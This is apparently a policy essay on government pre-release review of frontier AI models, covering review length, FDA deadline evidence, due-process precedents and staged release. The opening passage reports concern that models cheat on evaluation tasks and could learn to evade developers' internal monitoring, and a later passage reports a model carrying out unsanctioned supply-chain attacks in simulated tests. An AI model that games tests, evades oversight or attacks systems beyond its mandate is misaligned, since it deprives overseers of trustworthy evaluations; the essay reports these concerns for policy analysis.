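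With more time, METR might have built tasks that were harder to cheat on. But it also worried that later models might learn to evade the monitoring systems inside AI companies, and said that checking this would require deep access to those systems. A month of ordinary testing from outside wouldn't replace that access.

Evaluators can also learn more each day if they have better access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers from those who can see some of its internal workings or train it further. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind an answer can estimate the model's success rate with less random error than one who has to ask the same question repeatedly. Further training can bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. Developers worry that this access could reveal trade secrets, but evaluators can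 work through a controlled connection without receiving the model's weights.

### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days?

Proposed limits for the US order ranged from 14 to 90 days, and the final text allows up to 30. Thirty days include about 21 working days, so the American maximum is close to the European Code's minimum. Fourteen days include 10 working days, just enough for UK AISI's first two levels of testing if both go quickly. In 90 days, testers could complete all three levels and still have time for several rounds of repairs.

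Developers release models so often that a long review of one can easily overlap with the review of the next. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, found that in 2026, up to mid-July, Anthropic released a flagship text or reasoning model every 29 days on average and OpenAI released one every 35. If every release needed a review, the average number of models under review would be the length of the review divided by the interval between releases.

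| Length of review | Anthropic models under review | OpenAI models under review | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 30 days | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 90 days | 3.1 | 2.6 | 5.7 |

A 30-day review wouldn't stop Anthropic from releasing a model every 29 days, because the reviews could overlap. But the public would get each model about when the next one was ready. With a 90-day review, the company would be about three models ahead of its customers.

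A longer review window doesn't give the testers more staff. If they have enough people to examine one model a month properly and two arrive each month, a queue will grow whether the window is 30 days or 90. They can keep up only by hiring, working faster or giving some models a lighter check.

A lighter check would be reasonable for many of these releases, since Segreto counts small updates as well as big ones. OpenAI's biggest launches have been further apart, with 56 days between the general release of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Reviewing a model like Astra for a full month and a minor update for a few days would cause much less delay than reviewing every release for a month.

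### When is another day of testing worth it?

A simple model can show how the best length depends on the harm that officials expect. It's only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let D be the cost of each day of delay, H the expected harm from dangers that nobody has found if there is no review, and T the length of the review in days. Testing leaves a share e^(−kT) of that harm, so a higher k means faster testing. The total cost is

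D × T + H × e^(−kT)

Testers should continue as long as another day removes more expected harm than it costs. After T days, testing removes harm at a rate of kH × e^(−kT) a day. Setting this equal to D gives the best length:

T = (1/k) × ln(kH/D)

If k is 0.1, each day of testing removes a little under 10% of the remaining harm. If D is 1 and H is 100, so that releasing the model untested would be as bad as 100 days of delay, the best review lasts 10 × ln 10, or about 23 days. If H is 20, it lasts 10 × ln 2, or about 7 days. If H is 10 or less, the developer should release the model at once.

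Suppose officials think H is equally likely to be 20 or 100. The table gives the total cost for several lengths of review.

| Length of review | Cost if H is 20 | Cost if H is 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 16.9 | 56.7 | 36.8 |
| 14 days | 18.9 | 38.7 | 28.8 |
| 18 days | 21.3 | 34.5 | 27.9 |
| 23 days | 25.0 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| 30 days | 31.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| 90 days | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

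The best fixed review length is about 18 days, which the formula gives for the average H of 60. Reviewing the more dangerous model for 7 days makes the total loss 23.7 higher than the best review would, while reviewing the safer one for 23 days makes it only 8.1 higher. An official who is unsure how dangerous a model is should therefore choose a length nearer to 23 days than to 7.

Officials can do better by not fixing the length of a review in advance. If a week of testing is enough to tell which kind of model they have, they can stop then if it is the safer kind and continue to day 23 if it isn't. The average cost is then about 25, lower than for any fixed length. UK AISI's levels work similarly, because a surprising result in the quick tests leads to slower ones.

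In practice, H is much more uncertain than this. Suppose H is probably 10, in which case no review is worthwhile, but there is a 1% chance that it is 10,000. The average is then about 110, and the best review lasts 24 days. If the chance that H is 10,000 is only 0.1%, the average falls to about 20 and the best review lasts 7 days. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance in a case like this, so two sensible officials could agree on every test result and still differ by more than two weeks on how long the review should last.

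They could also disagree about how fast testing works. If k is 0.1, a 90-day review is best only if H is about 81,000. But if testing is slower and k is 0.02, 90 days is best when H is only about 300. So someone who wanted the original 90-day limit might have thought testing was slow, without expecting close to 81,000 days' worth of harm.

Faster testing doesn't always lead to a shorter review. If better access or more staff doubles k to 0.2, the best review length for the more dangerous model falls from 23 days to 15. For the safer model it stays at 7 days, but testing removes more of the harm in that time. If k is only 0.01 and H is 100, testing finds so little that it isn't worth any delay.

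The formula assumes that testers would eventually find every danger and that the developer could fix each one for free. If half of the expected harm comes from dangers that no test before release can reveal, the formula should include only the other half. The best review for the more dangerous model then takes 16 days instead of 23. A longer review wouldn't find the remaining dangers, which is a reason to keep monitoring the model after release.

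### What deadlines did to drug review

A deadline can also affect how well people work. The best evidence comes from the FDA, which has had deadlines for drug reviews since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency tries to decide on time. The deadline was six months for important new treatments and twelve months for most others. Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten when it renewed the law in 1997. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars.

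In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine that compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. It found that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later got a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, or were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The researchers then corrected their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out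 four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too.

The percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others, so four or five missing warnings make a large difference. The two sides also seem to have sorted the drugs differently. In the corrected data, 88 of 314 drugs were near a deadline, or 28%, far from a vast majority.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data, first looking at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline came in, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in the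 twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and moved to the tenth when the deadline was cut to ten.

They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, allowing for factors such as the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Compared with the rest, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. They also led to more safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the agency had been cutting short the last stage of its work, when it discusses the risks and decides what to tell doctors.

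Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed these results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious factors that could explain the pattern. After correcting the data and including those factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems. Neither side was neutral, since Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's reply in 2008 and Carpenter was defending his own earlier work.

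The evidence that the deadline affects timing is convincing, because the peak moved when Congress moved the deadline. Whether it affects safety is much less certain, because a drug with difficult side effects may take reviewers until the deadline and also cause more trouble later, even if nobody rushed.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that about 20% of drug approvals came in surges before the December holidays, and that these drugs led to more adverse effects. This makes rushing look like a more plausible explanation, because a drug's difficulty has less bearing on whether it is approved in December than on whether it is approved near its review deadline. Companies may still time their applications around the calendar. In a Cato Institute research brief of the same name, the three economists call such patterns a worldwide phenomenon.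 Abolishing official deadlines therefore wouldn't stop reviewers from rushing to meet unofficial ones.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may still do more good than harm, since patients also suffer when a useful drug arrives late. AI reviewers could keep a deadline but reduce the rush by finishing tests several days early and using the remaining time for analysis and discussion. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs from busy periods get another review before final approval. Officials could also take a second look at models whose reviews ended in the last few days before the deadline, or when several others were waiting.

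### What should happen when time runs out?

The effect of a 30-day limit depends on when the 30 days start and whether anything can pause the count. In US merger review, for example, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually to wait 30 days before completing the deal. The agencies can end the wait early. If they have serious concerns, they can demand many more documents in a "second request", and the companies then have to wait until 30 days after they have complied. If the agencies still object, they have to ask a court to block the merger.

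Suppose Heron went through a review under the same rules. Its developer submits the model on 1 March, and the first period ends on 31 March. On that last day, officials find signs that Heron can break into well-defended networks and ask for more records and better access. The developer provides them 40 days later, on 10 May. The second period ends on 9 June, 100 days after the review began. A review that starts with a 30-day period can therefore take longer than the 90 days in the May draft, although the developer could shorten it by providing the records and access sooner.

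AI reviewers have a good reason to copy this arrangement, because most mergers never get a second request. Reviewers could clear most models within the first period and spend their time on the few that worried them. But merging companies often agree to wait longer than the law requires, because they would rather negotiate than go to court. An AI developer that deals with the same officials every month might feel even more pressure to agree to a delay.

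The table compares the merger clock with three others.

| System | What starts the clock | What pauses or extends it | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | The companies' notifications | A second request | The deal can go ahead unless a court blocks it |
| US drug review | The company's application | A major change to the application can add three months | The drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it |
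| US framework for AI models | No public rule; the order counts back from a planned release to partners | No public rule | Nothing in the order stops the release |
| Chinese registration of chatbots | The company's filing, but there is no reliable public time limit | Repeated rounds of tests and changes | The service stays offline until the regulator accepts it |

Either default for a missed review deadline gives somebody a reason to delay. If the model can launch anyway, its developer gains by giving the testers slow connections and incomplete documents. If it can't launch without a decision, officials can block it by doing nothing, and they don't have to explain why.

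De Mooy favours a maximum review period followed by release. If the government wanted to keep restricting the model, it would have to name its legal authority and state its reasons. This would stop a review from turning into an indefinite ban, but it needs precise rules for counting the time so that the developer can't exploit it.

The review clock could start when the testers have working access to a nearly final model. It could pause if the developer cut off that access, so losing four days would move the deadline from day 30 to day 34. A major change to the model could add enough time to repeat the affected tests. A shortage of government staff shouldn't pause the clock, because the developer can't control it. Officials could have one fixed-length extension if they had found a specific danger, but not just because they hadn't finished.

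Release by default is more reasonable for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because only the closed model's developer can still act if testers find a danger on day 35. The case for holding a release until officials decide is much stronger for an open-weight model that did badly in the first tests.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release can reduce the downsides of waiting by giving some people the model while testing continues. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

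According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the version of Astra that most users got in September reviews code and repairs flaws but won't write attacks, even as demonstrations. The full version went first to a small group that included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders that it had launched in August with 16 security vendors. A separate programme, Daybreak Red, is for people who have permission to attack the systems they test.

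The earlier cost model can show when staged access is worthwhile. For the more dangerous version of Heron, with H at 100, suppose that vetted defenders get access after 7 days and the public after 23. Suppose also that the defenders' early access removes 40% of the daily cost of delay and that their use of the model accounts for 5% of the expected harm. The total cost is then 28.6, compared with 33.0 if everyone waits 23 days, even if the defenders never get the repairs that testers suggest after day 7. If defenders' access accounts for more than about 16% of the expected harm, for example because a partner might leak the model, staging costs more than making everyone wait.

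Leaks are a realistic worry. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* describes how a group on the chat platform Discord reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address from the company's naming conventions and using a contractor's access. Each new partner gives defenders more help but also gives outsiders another possible route to the model.

Defenders have limited time because open-weight models keep catching up. UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The institute regards the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become freely available, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

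If the gap is four months, a 30-day review that keeps the model from defenders uses a quarter of it, and a 90-day review uses three quarters. Under the US order, the government examines a model before other trusted partners get it. For a model that is especially good at finding flaws, it would probably be better to give a few well-protected defenders access after the first week of tests, as in the Heron example, and continue the review while they work.

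Testing can also continue after a model's release. UK AISI tested Astra before its launch, then published a new evaluation on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. In the new evaluation's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. A review before launch can't include every scenario that testers will later think of. OpenAI had also released GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, while outside testers were still working on it. They had started in early March and continued until late June.

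Officials could save time by leaving tests until after launch when they cover dangers that develop slowly or that the developer can quickly repair. They would still finish the tests for severe and immediate harm before launch, since a model could help someone attack a hospital on its first day. For the remaining tests, they would give the developer a completion date and agree on which results would lead to new restrictions.

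## What makes a review fair to the companies under it?

A review can finish on time and still treat a developer unfairly. Suppose officials ask the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, to limit its launch to 20 companies because the model is too good at hacking. The developer thinks the testers have misread a result, but it doesn't know which result, what the cutoff was or who could give a second opinion. US courts have dealt with similar complaints from a wind-farm company, two television networks and a man who ran a cinema. Their rulings would help a developer much more against a formal order than against a request.

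### Eight parts of a fair procedure

The table applies eight common elements of fair procedure to Heron and compares them with what the public knows about US practice in 2026.

| Element | What it would mean for Heron | US practice, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Officials warn the developer before they restrict the model | Anthropic's order took effect immediately; OpenAI had a month of talks |
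| A known standard | The developer can look up what leads to a restriction | The benchmarks are classified and the framework is secret |
| Written reasons | Officials explain which evidence meets the standard | Anthropic said its letter gave no specific details |
| A chance to answer | The developer can show, for example, that Heron cheated on a test | No public rule |
| Like treatment | A rival with the same results gets the same decision | No published decisions to compare |
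| An impartial decision-maker | The official gains nothing from Heron's success or failure | Several agencies take part, and some also want to use the models |
| Appeal | Somebody else can reverse the decision | None in the executive order |
| A route out | The developer knows which repairs would end the restriction | Anthropic negotiated its own |

Most of these elements are of little use without the others. A right of appeal won't help Heron's developer if it has no written reasons to appeal against, and reasons are hard to dispute without a standard to compare them with.

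Five senators asked the administration about most of these elements on 3 August, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). They asked how companies could present technical evidence, how long decisions would take and whether anyone would reconsider them. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated way around a model's safeguards from a weakness the developer can repair, and both from a capability too dangerous to release. Without these distinctions, officials could treat two developers with the same problem very differently.

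### A closed list of decisions

De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five determinations. For Heron, they might work like this:

- **Proceed.** Heron launches as planned.
- **Proceed with conditions.** Heron can launch once its developer has blocked a trick that got past the safeguards.
- **Limited deployment.** Only certain organisations, such as hospitals and banks, can use Heron at first.
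- **Bounded delay pending additional evidence.** Officials get ten more days to repeat a test whose result they doubt.
- **Restriction under an identified legal authority.** Officials stop the release and name the law that lets them do so.

Officials would have to give written reasons for each decision, based on published standards. They could leave out details only where national security required it. The developer would also learn how to get a restriction lifted and could appeal to a different government authority.

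The list is useful mainly because officials can't choose an outcome outside it. They couldn't leave Heron's status undefined, with no block in place but a general understanding that it shouldn't launch. The limits on GPT-5.6 would have counted as a limited deployment, so officials would have had to explain in writing why only about 20 companies could have the model.

"Proceed with conditions" is the weakest item on De Mooy's list, because a condition could be almost anything. Officials could still make release conditional on a promise like Anthropic's to provide computing power for government research, unless the published standards ruled that out. It would help to require each condition to address a danger that officials found in the model and to end when the developer has fixed the problem.

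The five determinations also differ in legal force. Under a voluntary framework, Heron's developer could ignore a condition or a delay, and only the last determination would bind it. This is an advantage if officials are honest about the difference, because the developer would know whether it had received advice or an order.

### The wind farms near a Navy site

The closest US precedent on a company's access to the government's evidence is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014), usually called Ralls v. CFIUS. CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is a group of federal agencies that checks foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Ralls, owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies in Oregon to build wind farms near a Navy installation, and notified CFIUS only after completing the purchase. In 2012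 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them.

Ralls could send evidence to the committee but never saw the evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure when the government takes someone's property. It said that before the president acted, the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) quotes the court's explanation that Ralls never had the chance to "tailor its submission" to the government's concerns. Heron's developer would have the same problem if it gave officials 500 pages of test results without knowing which results concerned them.

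In Ralls, the judges held that they could review the procedure that led to the president's decision, even though the statute barred courts from reviewing the decision itself. A court that followed that ruling could therefore make officials show Heron's developer their evidence, but it wouldn't decide whether Heron was safe.

The ruling makes a large exception for classified evidence, which the government can withhold. It can do so even when a court doubts that the company can mount a real defence without that evidence, according to *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014). The US benchmarks for AI models are classified, so Heron's developer might receive a file without the score or most of the reasons. The ruling would probably have helped Anthropic more in June. The report that led to the order against Anthropic came from researchers at Amazon, and a private company's findings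 are less likely to be classified than the NSA's.

Ralls also won because it already owned the wind-farm companies when the president acted. Anthropic was in a similar position, with a model on the market and customers using it. Heron's developer owns Heron too, but a court might doubt that ownership includes a right to release it on a particular date. The government could argue that it was only asking the developer to wait, whereas Ralls had to sell. But the court in Ralls said the government can't escape its duties just by announcing in advance that it may take property later.

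Wakeman expected some companies to complete their deals first and notify the committee afterwards, because ownership would give them stronger rights. AI developers could release a model before talking to the government for the same reason. A review scheme can avoid this by giving developers the same rights before release as after it.

The ruling led the government to hand over unclassified documents when the case went back to the lower court, as described in *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*.

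### Fair notice of the rules

A company also needs to know what a rule requires before it can follow it. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned three broadcasts that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had found indecent. Two were live award shows on Fox in which celebrities swore. The third, on ABC, showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. The FCC's guidance at the time gave weight to whether such material was repeated or dwelt on. In 2004, after all three broadcasts, the commission decided that a single swear word could be enough. It then applied the new policy to the old broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, about $1.2 million in total.

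The Supreme Court ruled that the networks hadn't had fair notice. It said rules must be clear so that companies know what the law demands and can obey it, and so that officials don't enforce the rules arbitrarily. Courts apply this requirement more strictly when a rule affects speech.

The Court also explained that a rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact has to be proved, not merely because that fact is difficult to prove. If officials restricted every model that took over a simulated network three times in ten attempts, Heron's developer might struggle to predict the model's score, but it would know which score triggered the restriction. It wouldn't know what triggered a rule for "state-of-the-art" models with "national security risks", two terms that the US framework reportedly leaves undefined.

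However, the fair-notice doctrine mainly protects companies from punishment under unclear rules, and the framework doesn't punish anyone, as far as the public knows. The doctrine would also have been hard to use against the suspension of Fable 5, because the Commerce Department told Anthropic what to do from then on and didn't fine it for the three days the model was on sale. The department could argue that its letter was the notice. A developer would have a much stronger case if officials fined it for something it did before any letter arrived.

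A developer's chances may also depend on which court hears the case. SNR and Northstar (2018), two companies that had lost in the D.C. Circuit, told the Supreme Court that five appeals courts require clear notice of an agency's interpretation of a rule, while the D.C. Circuit requires only notice that the agency might adopt it. The companies had an interest in making the difference look large, since the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when lower courts disagree.

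### Film censors and the 30-day wait

Maryland once made it illegal to show a film that the state's board of censors hadn't approved. Freedman, who had a theatre in Baltimore, showed "Revenge at Daybreak" without submitting it to the board, and the state convicted him. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

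The Court accepted that a state could ask to see films in advance, but only if it protected their makers and exhibitors from the censors in three ways:

1. The censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it does.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it.
3. The court must decide quickly.

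The Court worried that a censor would care less about free expression than a judge would, because the censor's job is to censor. If going to court took too long, the censor's decision would be final in practice. In the one Maryland case whose timing the Court knew, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six months to win on appeal. The state's highest court had overruled the censorship board in every reported case. Many exhibitors who couldn't wait that long may therefore have given up on films they had a right to show.

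Such a wait would hurt an AI developer even more. Anthropic releases about one flagship model a month, so if it won a six-month appeal, the model under review would already be about six releases out of date.

The Supreme Court applied the rule again in Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack (1968), finding that Chicago's procedure, which took 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court, was too slow. A mandatory 90-day review of AI models would look doubtful by that standard. A 30-day review might be acceptable, since the Court never set an exact limit and testing a model takes longer than watching a film.

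If these rules applied to Heron, officials would have 30 days to test it. On the last day they would either let it launch or ask a judge to stop it, and they would have to persuade the judge that it was dangerous. The Court pointed to New York's law on obscene books as a model for the states. That law required a hearing within a day of the parties stating their cases and a decision within two days of the hearing. A judge would need longer to understand how an AI model had broken into a network. But the Court also suggested letting exhibitors submit films early enough to settle any dispute before opening night, and AI developers could likewise submit models that were nearly finished.

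Using Freedman this way faces two obstacles. The US framework is voluntary, at least officially, while Maryland's law carried a criminal penalty. And in Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court decided that these safeguards aren't required for permits that have nothing to do with what people say, such as those for events in a park. The government could argue that a hacking test is similar, because officials don't care what opinions the model expresses.

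### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The argument that releasing a model is speech is strongest when the release publishes information. A research paper that explains how to train a model is plainly speech, and there is a good case for treating source code the same way, since programmers read and learn from it. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), two of three appeals judges ruled that export rules requiring a licence to publish encryption code lacked the safeguards from Freedman. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, which means it isn't binding precedent.

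The argument is also strong if officials object to what a model says. If they held Heron back until it stopped criticising the president, a court would probably see this as censorship.

Open-weight models are a harder case. US export rules have an exception for software that is already widely available. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this exception reflects First Amendment values of free access to information, and that it gives Anthropic a plausible defence. The exception seems to fit open-weight models even better, because anyone can copy them, whereas Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 but not download it. But nobody reads a model's billions of weights for the ideas in them, so the government could say that it is regulating what the weights can do.

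The free-speech argument is weakest when a model acts by itself. If Heron breaks into a hospital's network, the attack isn't protected speech just because Heron wrote the commands as text.

*Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a pseudonymous essay in speechmap, argues that the new classifiers on Fable 5 are the first limit on a leading model's speech that a government has negotiated. It objects mainly that Anthropic and the Commerce Department agreed on them in private, with no published standard and no way to challenge them. The objection is serious because the new classifier also interrupts lawful coding requests. But companies are free to decide what their own products refuse to do, and Anthropic presents the classifier as its own work. Showing that the government had restricted speech would require evidence that officials had insisted on the classifier.

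A court could give different answers for different things a model does. For example, it could be strict about rules on what Heron may discuss and more lenient about a test of whether Heron can take over a network.

### When there is no decision to challenge

All these cases began with a formal act, such as an order, a fine or a conviction. A developer under the US framework might never receive one.

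Section 5(c) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) rules out any enforceable right, "substantive or procedural", so if officials kept Heron for 45 days instead of 30, its developer couldn't sue just because they had broken the order. This clause is standard in executive orders, and it doesn't remove rights that come from the Constitution or from laws passed by Congress. But a developer suing under those would still have to show that the government had done something to it.

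A White House official told Quartz (2026) that the government doesn't approve releases and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". If that is true, OpenAI chose to limit GPT-5.6 and has no government decision to challenge in court.

Companies seem to see it differently. In May, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were working with the government partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The Commerce Department took such a step in June when it issued its order. Officials had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause its release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

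Ropes & Gray also expects milder pressure. If most large developers join a voluntary scheme, customers and officials may start to treat participation as normal, and a company that stays out may have to explain why.

Wakeman's account of CFIUS shows how informal pressure can replace formal decisions. Between 2008 and 2012, the committee carried out 168 full investigations, and companies withdrew from 38 of them. The president made a formal decision in only one case, Ralls. Some companies may have withdrawn for ordinary business reasons. But a company that expects to lose often prefers to abandon a deal quietly, because a presidential order would publicly identify it as a threat to national security. An AI developer would have the same reason to avoid a public fight, and would also need to work with the same officials on its next model.

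The law offers some protection against informal pressure. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship even though the distributors were legally free to ignore the lists. A developer could use the same reasoning if officials had threatened it and a court accepted that releasing the model was speech, but the threat would be hard to prove without a record of it.

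The senators therefore asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally request changes to a model, including when they mention a possible export control. They also asked how officials record such requests. Officials could solve much of the problem by writing a short note for each request that states who made it, what they wanted and whether anything would happen if the developer refused.

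Formal export orders are also harder to challenge than they may seem. De Mooy lists export controls among the fields where companies already have basic procedural rights, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, as Ralls did, but it can't simply argue that the department's decision was unreasonable.

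### Unequal treatment

The government hasn't published its reasons for letting roughly 100 organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 but only about 20 companies preview GPT-5.6. The difference may have been justified, since the models had different safeguards and only Mythos 5 had already been on sale. But without those reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the government applied the same standards to both.

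The companies also started with different information. Semafor reported that officials mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions about the framework. The administration could say that it consulted the companies whose models the rules would cover, and Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. That is a reasonable way to choose whom to consult, but it isn't a reason to keep the finished document from the companies left out. Even if some of it has to stay secret, officials could show it to any developer that signs the same confidentiality agreement as OpenAI.

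Some companies under review also want to sell to the government. Three days after the executive order, President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that relies on a company's models might be reluctant to restrict them, or might use the review as leverage in a contract dispute. Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, which is suing the administration for the framework, says the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that refused to allow some uses of their technology. Officials could address the concern without conceding that accusation if they kept people who negotiate a company's AI contracts out of decisions about its models, and recorded any contacts between negotiators and reviewers.

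The choice of trusted partners affects many more companies, and neither the developer nor the government has to publish the criteria. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Suppose two security firms compete for the same customers, and one gets Heron six weeks before the other. The first firm can find flaws in its customers' software that its rival can't, and advertise this. A bank with early access can also repair its systems before a competitor knows that anything is wrong.

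De Mooy calls this "industrial policy without accountability" and worries that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never be able to negotiate for access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* goes further and argues that, if developers need approval for their partner lists, the government controls the distribution of frontier AI without a law giving it that power. Whether this is true depends on how often officials reject a name, which the public doesn't know.

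Some inequality is unavoidable, because early access only helps defenders if attackers don't have it too. Officials can still choose fairly among defenders by publishing a few criteria, such as how many people depend on an organisation's systems, whether it can keep the model secure and whether it has staff who can fix the flaws it finds. Any organisation could then apply, and officials could tell those they reject which criterion they missed while keeping the list of accepted organisations secret.

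### The government's side

Officials have three good arguments against giving companies full legal rights in a review.

The first is that an explanation can be dangerous. If officials tell Heron's developer exactly how a tester broke into a well-defended network, they are also giving it a guide to breaking in. The explanation may also reveal what US intelligence knows about foreign hackers. This justifies limiting who sees the reasons, but officials could still give a full explanation to a few of the developer's employees or lawyers with security clearances and a shorter one to the rest of the company. A start-up might have nobody with a clearance, so the government would need to provide a cleared lawyer or expert to act for it.

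Officials also need the flexibility to change what they test. A standard written in January may be out of date by June, and a developer could comply with it fully and still release something dangerous. Officials don't need the same flexibility over whether to give reasons or hear an appeal, because those duties don't go out of date when models improve.

The most convincing argument for stopping access before a hearing is the need for speed. Loveless sets out the case for the Commerce Department's action in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe foreigners could use a model for cyberattacks, the cautious choice is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Courts often accept this in real emergencies, as long as the company gets a hearing soon afterwards.

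In Ralls, the court weighed the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. Judges don't put numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows why "soon afterwards" is important. Suppose an order would keep Heron off the market for 30 days at a cost of $5 million a day, and one in ten such orders is a mistake that a hearing would correct.

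| When the hearing takes place | Days a correction would save | Average saving per order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 30 | $15 million |
| 3 days after it | 27 | $13.5 million |
| 18 days after it | 12 | $6 million |
| Never | 0 | $0 |

Stopping a release before hearing from the developer does the developer little harm if the hearing comes three days later. The hearing loses most of its benefit if it comes after 18 days, which is how long the controls on Anthropic lasted. Officials could therefore have the power to stop a release at once, with an order that expires after three days unless they have given the developer their reasons and an independent official has heard its reply.

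The senators want the government to be able to act quickly, but they also argue that predictable rules are good for security, because customers may choose Chinese models if American ones can disappear without warning. They wrote that the share price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5. Other news may have contributed, but a hospital that lost its main AI supplier overnight would have good reason to look for a second one.

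## What should the public learn about a review's results?

A developer that gets written reasons knows why officials restricted its model, but a hospital waiting for the model may learn nothing. Officials can usually tell the public that a review took place, how long it lasted, how it ended and roughly why, but they need to be more careful about releasing the technical findings. Britain already publishes many of its findings, while the United States publishes very little about American models.

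### Fewer reports on American models

In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each. According to the o1 report, the model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model. The reports came out about four weeks after Sonnet's launch and two weeks after o1's, so writing them didn't delay either launch.

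After the American institute became CAISI in 2025, it published evaluations of Chinese models, including one of Kimi K2 Thinking. In spring 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the new executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* points out. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

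If officials gave that instruction, it didn't stop every report. CAISI (2026) published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, six days later, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute. NIST's list of publications also includes a later item on GLM-5.3. Either the pause was short or it didn't apply to Chinese models.

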